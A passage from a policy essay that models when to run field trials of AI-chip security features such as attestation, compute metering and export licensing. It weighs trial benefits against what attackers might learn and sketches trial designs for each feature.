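A trial helps most with the features that people have most reason to doubt. But nobody knows q beforehand, and a maker that overrates its own product will see little need for a trial. Wrongly skipping a trial is worse than running an unnecessary one. Running one when q is 0.2 lowers the chance of holding by 3 points, while skipping one when q is 0.8 lowers it by 18.

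Among other simplifications, the model treats the four variables as independent, although a choice that raises d often raises x as well. It also assumes a single fault, but this has little effect on the result. If the same 50% risk came from two independent faults, the trial with good repairs would raise the chance of holding to 56.0% instead of 57.6%.

Treating the outcome as all or nothing matters more. Avellar (2026) argues in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a mechanism can be worth having even if people can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. That is right for smugglers, but a state that wants to break a treaty will pay the extra cost, so in that case it is fair to say the mechanism either holds or fails.

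### The cost of a trial and the value of a warning

The formula omits the cost of a trial and the value of a warning about a fault that the maker can't repair. Suppose that relying on a feature has a value of 100 units if the feature holds and −50 if it fails, and that not relying on it has a value of 0. The other inputs stay as before, with x at 0.1.

| | No trial | Trial, r = 0.7 | Trial, r = 0.1 |
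|---|---|---|---|
| Officials rely and the feature holds | 50% | 57.6% | 46.8% |
| Officials rely and the feature fails | 50% | 36.4% | 35.2% |
| Officials decide not to rely | 0% | 6% | 18% |
| Expected value before the trial's cost | 25 | 39.4 | 29.2 |

With good repairs, the trial is worth up to 14.4 units. With poor repairs it is worth up to 4.2, even though the feature is less likely to hold than it would be without a trial. That gain comes entirely from the 18% of cases in which officials learn of the fault and decide not to rely on the feature. If they would rely on it anyway, because a treaty was already signed or an export deal already announced, the expected value with poor repairs drops to 20.2, which is worse than having no trial.

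If the loss from failure were less than about 22 units, the trial with poor repairs would not be worthwhile, even with officials who were ready to walk away. The case for a trial of a hard-to-repair feature therefore depends on how bad a failure would be, and it is much stronger for a treaty than for a rule about export paperwork.

The trial would probably cost little compared with these stakes, at least for features that need only software, such as the timing check, which is estimated to cost under $1 million. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, urges chip designers to start experimenting with such checks. Red teams, planted violations and lost computing time would add to the cost. If one unit in the table were $1 million, the trial with poor repairs would be worth running at any cost up to $4.2 million.

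### Choosing the terms

How adversarial a trial's setting is depends mostly on where the chips are. CNAS distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they don't care who knows. A trial should start in guarded data centers with cooperative operators and expand beyond them only if the extra learning justifies it.

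That condition is demanding in the model. If moving the trial to exported chips raises x from 0.1 to 0.3, then with good repairs d would have to rise from 0.4 to above 0.92 to compensate. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* reaches a similar ordering by different reasoning. It proposes rewarding chipmakers for security features with more access to allied and neutral markets, but not to China or Russia, because of the risk of circumvention.

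Log-only operation lowers x and removes nearly all the burden on customers. Developers of AI agents use a similar method. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey, describes a "shadow mode" in which an agent works on real inputs while its operators block any outside effects. According to the survey, developers can use recordings from this stage to start the set of tests they repeat after every change. A chip maker could likewise replay a year of logged license requests against each new version of the server. This would have a good chance of catching a fault like Microsoft's, which arrived with an update long after the program's launch.

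Using separate keys for each trial and each chip generation limits how much an attacker can carry forward. The keys that issue licenses and run the servers are easy to separate, but the key fused into a chip is not, so a trial on existing hardware puts at risk the key that the chip will use later. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by measurable traits of its hardware instead of its key, because someone who holds the chip might extract the key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A trial with thousands of chips could show whether it still works when many more GPUs look alike.

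Inviting attackers raises d more than anything else. If they raise it from 0.05 to 0.6, the exposure the trial can accept goes from 3% to 30%. *AI Integrity* (2026), which is about hidden backdoors in AI systems, describes a government precedent, Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which an NSA team simulated attacks on American infrastructure and military networks using only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment. The paper recommends starting with a pilot, expanding in phases, and confining some of the attacks to dedicated test systems. A chip trial could do the same by giving the attackers an isolated cluster that runs the trial firmware but accepts only test licenses. A team limited to public tools would show the minimum a state could do, so the result would be useful mainly if the team succeeded.

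### Rehearsals, records and an end date

Some faults will not occur during a trial unless the organizers cause them, for example by letting permits expire on purpose or replacing the issuer's key halfway through. In the licensing design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each license carries a number, and the chip rejects any license numbered lower than the last one it used. If the issuer restored its database from a week-old backup, it could therefore send thousands of honest customers licenses that their chips would refuse. An afternoon spent rehearsing such a restore would reveal the problem.

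Replacing a stolen key may be impossible. In the off-switch design, the issuer's public key sits permanently in the chip's circuits. If a thief stole the matching private key, the issuer could not switch to a new key on chips already sold unless those chips had left the factory with a spare. This fault has an r close to zero, so the time to look for it is before the design is final.

A treaty might also require several governments to approve each license. Ansari finds no prototype of such a scheme and lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question. If each of five governments is unreachable on 5% of days, independently of the others, a rule that needs all five to approve will fail on about 23% of days, while a rule that needs any three will fail on about one day in 860. In a real crisis the absences would not be independent, and some would be deliberate, so a rehearsal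 should include a signatory that refuses to approve.

Independent record-keeping raises d, because a fault counts as found only if somebody notices it and has no reason to keep quiet. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends a testing period in which companies choose their own method before BIS mandates one. Arranging for outside auditors would take some work because, as Avellar notes, no accreditation system for them exists yet.

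Delayed disclosure lowers x, but it can also lower r if the maker does nothing during the delay. The organizers can publish rates of false alarms and the causes of ordinary breakdowns at once, because these are of little use to an attacker. They should report a circumvention path immediately to the maker and to the officials who might rely on the feature, and publish it when most chips have the patch or after a fixed deadline, whichever comes first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a good reason for publishing. It proposes realistic pilots of new ways to verify what AI companies do, with a public account of what failed, so that the strictest forms of auditing are ready when they are needed most, for instance between the United States and China.

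Rules for stopping a trial should be in writing before the first chip starts reporting. One rule can come from the model: end the trial unless each extra point of x brings about two extra points of d if repairs are good, or nearly twelve if they are poor. Suppose repairs are good and another three months would raise d from 0.40 to 0.45 and x from 0.10 to 0.13. The chance of holding would fall from 57.6% to 57.2%, so the trial should end. Nobody will know these figures precisely, but if a red team has found nothing new for months while more people gain access to the chips, that is a fair sign that the trial should end.

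The trial should also stop if wrongful refusals pass an agreed rate, and its keys and servers should expire on a set date so that officials can't gradually come to rely on them after it ends. This is a real risk because, according to rebuilding.tech, BIS has already made one kind of export authorization depend on the applicant's ability to verify that chips have not left the destination country, and named timed replies as a possible method. An applicant who uses timed replies for that purpose is no longer just testing them.

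### Comparing the three features

The next table applies the model to attestation, metering and licensing. The inputs are judgments based on the evidence on each feature, and another reader could reasonably set any of them 0.2 higher or lower.

| Trial | q | d | r | x | Holds without a trial | Holds with a trial | Largest x at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation in cooperative data centers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 50% | 66.2% | 26% |
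| Metering with cooperative developers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 20% | 34.2% | 44% |
| Licensing in guarded data centers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 40% | 46.8% | 23% |
| Licensing on exported chips | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 40% | 38.5% | 27% |

Attestation gets a very low x because researchers and states can already buy chips that have it. Metering gets the highest q because nobody has built a protected meter for AI chips, and a low r because some of its faults will be in the circuits. Exposure would do the most harm to licensing, because owners have the strongest reason to defeat a feature that can stop their chips. These figures favor trying attestation now, metering as soon as a prototype exists, and licensing only behind guards.

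The attestation row describes a domestic regulator and cooperative sites. If the adversary were a state that holds the chips, the physical attacks of 2025 would raise q and lower r, and officials would mostly learn from a trial not to rely on attestation alone.

### A trial of attestation

Most of the equipment for a trial is already in place. The trial could enroll 9,000 of the newer Nvidia GPUs in Fleet Intelligence, 300 in each of 30 data centers, for a year. Intel released its last five rounds of security fixes over two years, so a year on a similar schedule would include about two rounds and show how long operators take to install them.

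An outside auditor would run a second verifier on the same signed reports and keep its results from the operators. Any disagreement between the two verifiers would point to a stale list or a missed update. The auditor also needs to know which chips are physically in the building. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia will go on inspecting customers' sites once it has delivered the hardware, to make sure that nobody has moved it somewhere the export rules forbid. The trial could reuse those inspections.

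The organizers would plant 300 violations, such as chips running withdrawn firmware, without telling the auditor where. They would also swap boards between sites, sometimes filing the paperwork and sometimes not, to see whether the auditor can tell a repair from a diversion.

### A trial of metering

A metering trial needs records to check the meter's readings against. One cluster of 1,000 chips, used by a developer willing to share its records, would be enough to start. Ansari suggests adapting the existing debugging counters for domestic regulation where providers cooperate, and reserving sealed processors for international use. A first trial could therefore use the counters, though they would not stop someone from cheating.

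Several independent records could be used to check them, including the chip-hours that cloud providers already log for billing and the building's electricity meter readings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes gathering raw evidence of computing from the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without a processor that both sides have to trust. It does not address undeclared chips.

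Suppose the developer's log shows 10²⁴ operations for a training run, the counters show 9.8 × 10²³, and the electricity used is consistent with anything from 7 × 10²³ to 1.3 × 10²⁴. These records agree, but the electricity estimate is only precise enough to expose an operator who hid half of the run, not one who hid a fifth. Ansari found no published error rates for detecting training from power use, and this trial could produce some.

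The hardest test is a training run split across two clusters. A developer could train a model on one, save it, and continue on another whose meters start from zero. Petrie and Aarne propose logging outside data as it enters and possibly holding it back for months before a chip may use it. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months. The trial should include a split run, for which the correct total is the sum of both parts. It should also record how often the delay holds up ordinary data, because developers will judge the meter by that.

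### A trial of licensing

A licensing trial would use about 2,000 chips in two guarded data centers. For the first three months, the feature would only keep logs. Then, if the owners agreed and were compensated, the organizers would let licenses lapse on 200 chips and watch what the staff do. One site should have no internet connection, since Petrie and Aarne point out that licenses can arrive by any channel, including a one-way link that lets no data out.

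The main thing to measure is how long a license should last. If each license states the oldest firmware version it permits, as Petrie and Aarne propose, a shorter license gets patches onto chips sooner but requires more renewals, each of which could fail. The table assumes a fleet of one million chips and one failed renewal in 10,000.

| License length | Renewals a day | Chips wrongly blocked a day | Longest a chip can keep running unpatched firmware |
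|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 143,000 | 14 | 7 days |
| 30 days | 33,000 | 3 | 30 days |
| 90 days | 11,000 | 1 | 90 days |

A trial would measure the failure rate and show whether operators start hoarding their licensed usage. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the license counts clock cycles instead of days, an owner can leave a chip idle and save its allowance for later.

The trial should also compare ways of penalizing an expired license. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticizes existing proposals for being either on or off, and argues for continuous control over a chip's speed. A mild slowdown does less harm when a license is wrongly refused, and gives staff time to fix the error. The benefit may be small on large training jobs, because chips that work in step wait for the slowest one. If one chip in a job of 1,000 drops to half speed, the other 999 may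 slow down with it.

A licensing trial in the next year or two would have to test firmware on existing chips, and would provide little evidence about the scattered security blocks in the off-switch design.

### The case for holding back

The best general argument for waiting is that a maker can still start a trial next year but cannot take back what attackers learn from one. The argument is strongest for the emergency feature, which in the earlier example had a 95% chance of surviving attack without a trial. The maker's extra searching can raise that only to 97%, so a trial is worthwhile only if x is below about 2%, but the state's 10,000 extra hours with exported chips give an x of about 49%.

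A feature that only works by surprise should be kept away from anyone who might want to defeat it. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a reason to have one ready is that the risks from AI might change quickly. The loss of trust abroad is also a reason for caution. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the trade associations wanted a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. That request is fair, but without field measurements a review would have little evidence to work with.

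The 95% figure covers only attacks. The feature could also fail by itself when it is first turned on, and the histories of VMware, Microsoft and the South African meters make that possibility hard to dismiss. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an ordinary fault serious enough to ruin the feature's one use. The chance of success without a trial is then 95% of 70%, or about 67%. If a guarded trial finds 60% of such faults and the maker repairs 80% of those, the chance of success rises to about 82%, and the trial is worthwhile for any x below about 18%. An exported trial would lower the chance of success to about 42%. Even the emergency feature should therefore have a trial, but a guarded one that involves as few people as possible.

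A harder problem with holding a feature back is how to turn it on later. Most ways of keeping one in reserve need the chip owner's cooperation.

| What stays in reserve | How it would reach a hostile owner's chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feature | A firmware update sent in the crisis | The owner declines to install it |
| A built-in blocking function, switched off | A signed command | The owner disconnects the chips, and may have studied the function for years |
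| The refusal to renew licenses | Nothing needs to arrive, since the licenses run out | Licensing must already be in routine use |
| Alarm thresholds and the timing of checks | An update that chips need before they get their next license | Licensing must already be in routine use |

Any feature that has to receive a message to work fails if the chip's owner unplugs the network cable. A chipmaker could secretly add the function in an ordinary update years ahead, but its discovery would damage trust in the company far more than an open trial would. Governments could still leave an installed feature unused, as CNAS suggests, but with licensing they would have to run the renewal system from the start and approve every renewal.

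The maker can keep the final alarm thresholds and the timing of checks out of every trial, and can keep the code that blocks a chip out of trial firmware until a site has guards. It should not hold back the routine parts, such as renewals, updates and key replacement, because the emergency feature would need all of them to work on the first day. Petrie and Aarne describe another part that needs early scrutiny, a fallback version for buyers who may want a guaranteed minimum level of performance that no later rule can take away. If that version contained a vulnerability, the maker could not patch it without the users' cooperation, so a red team should examine it before any chip ships with it.
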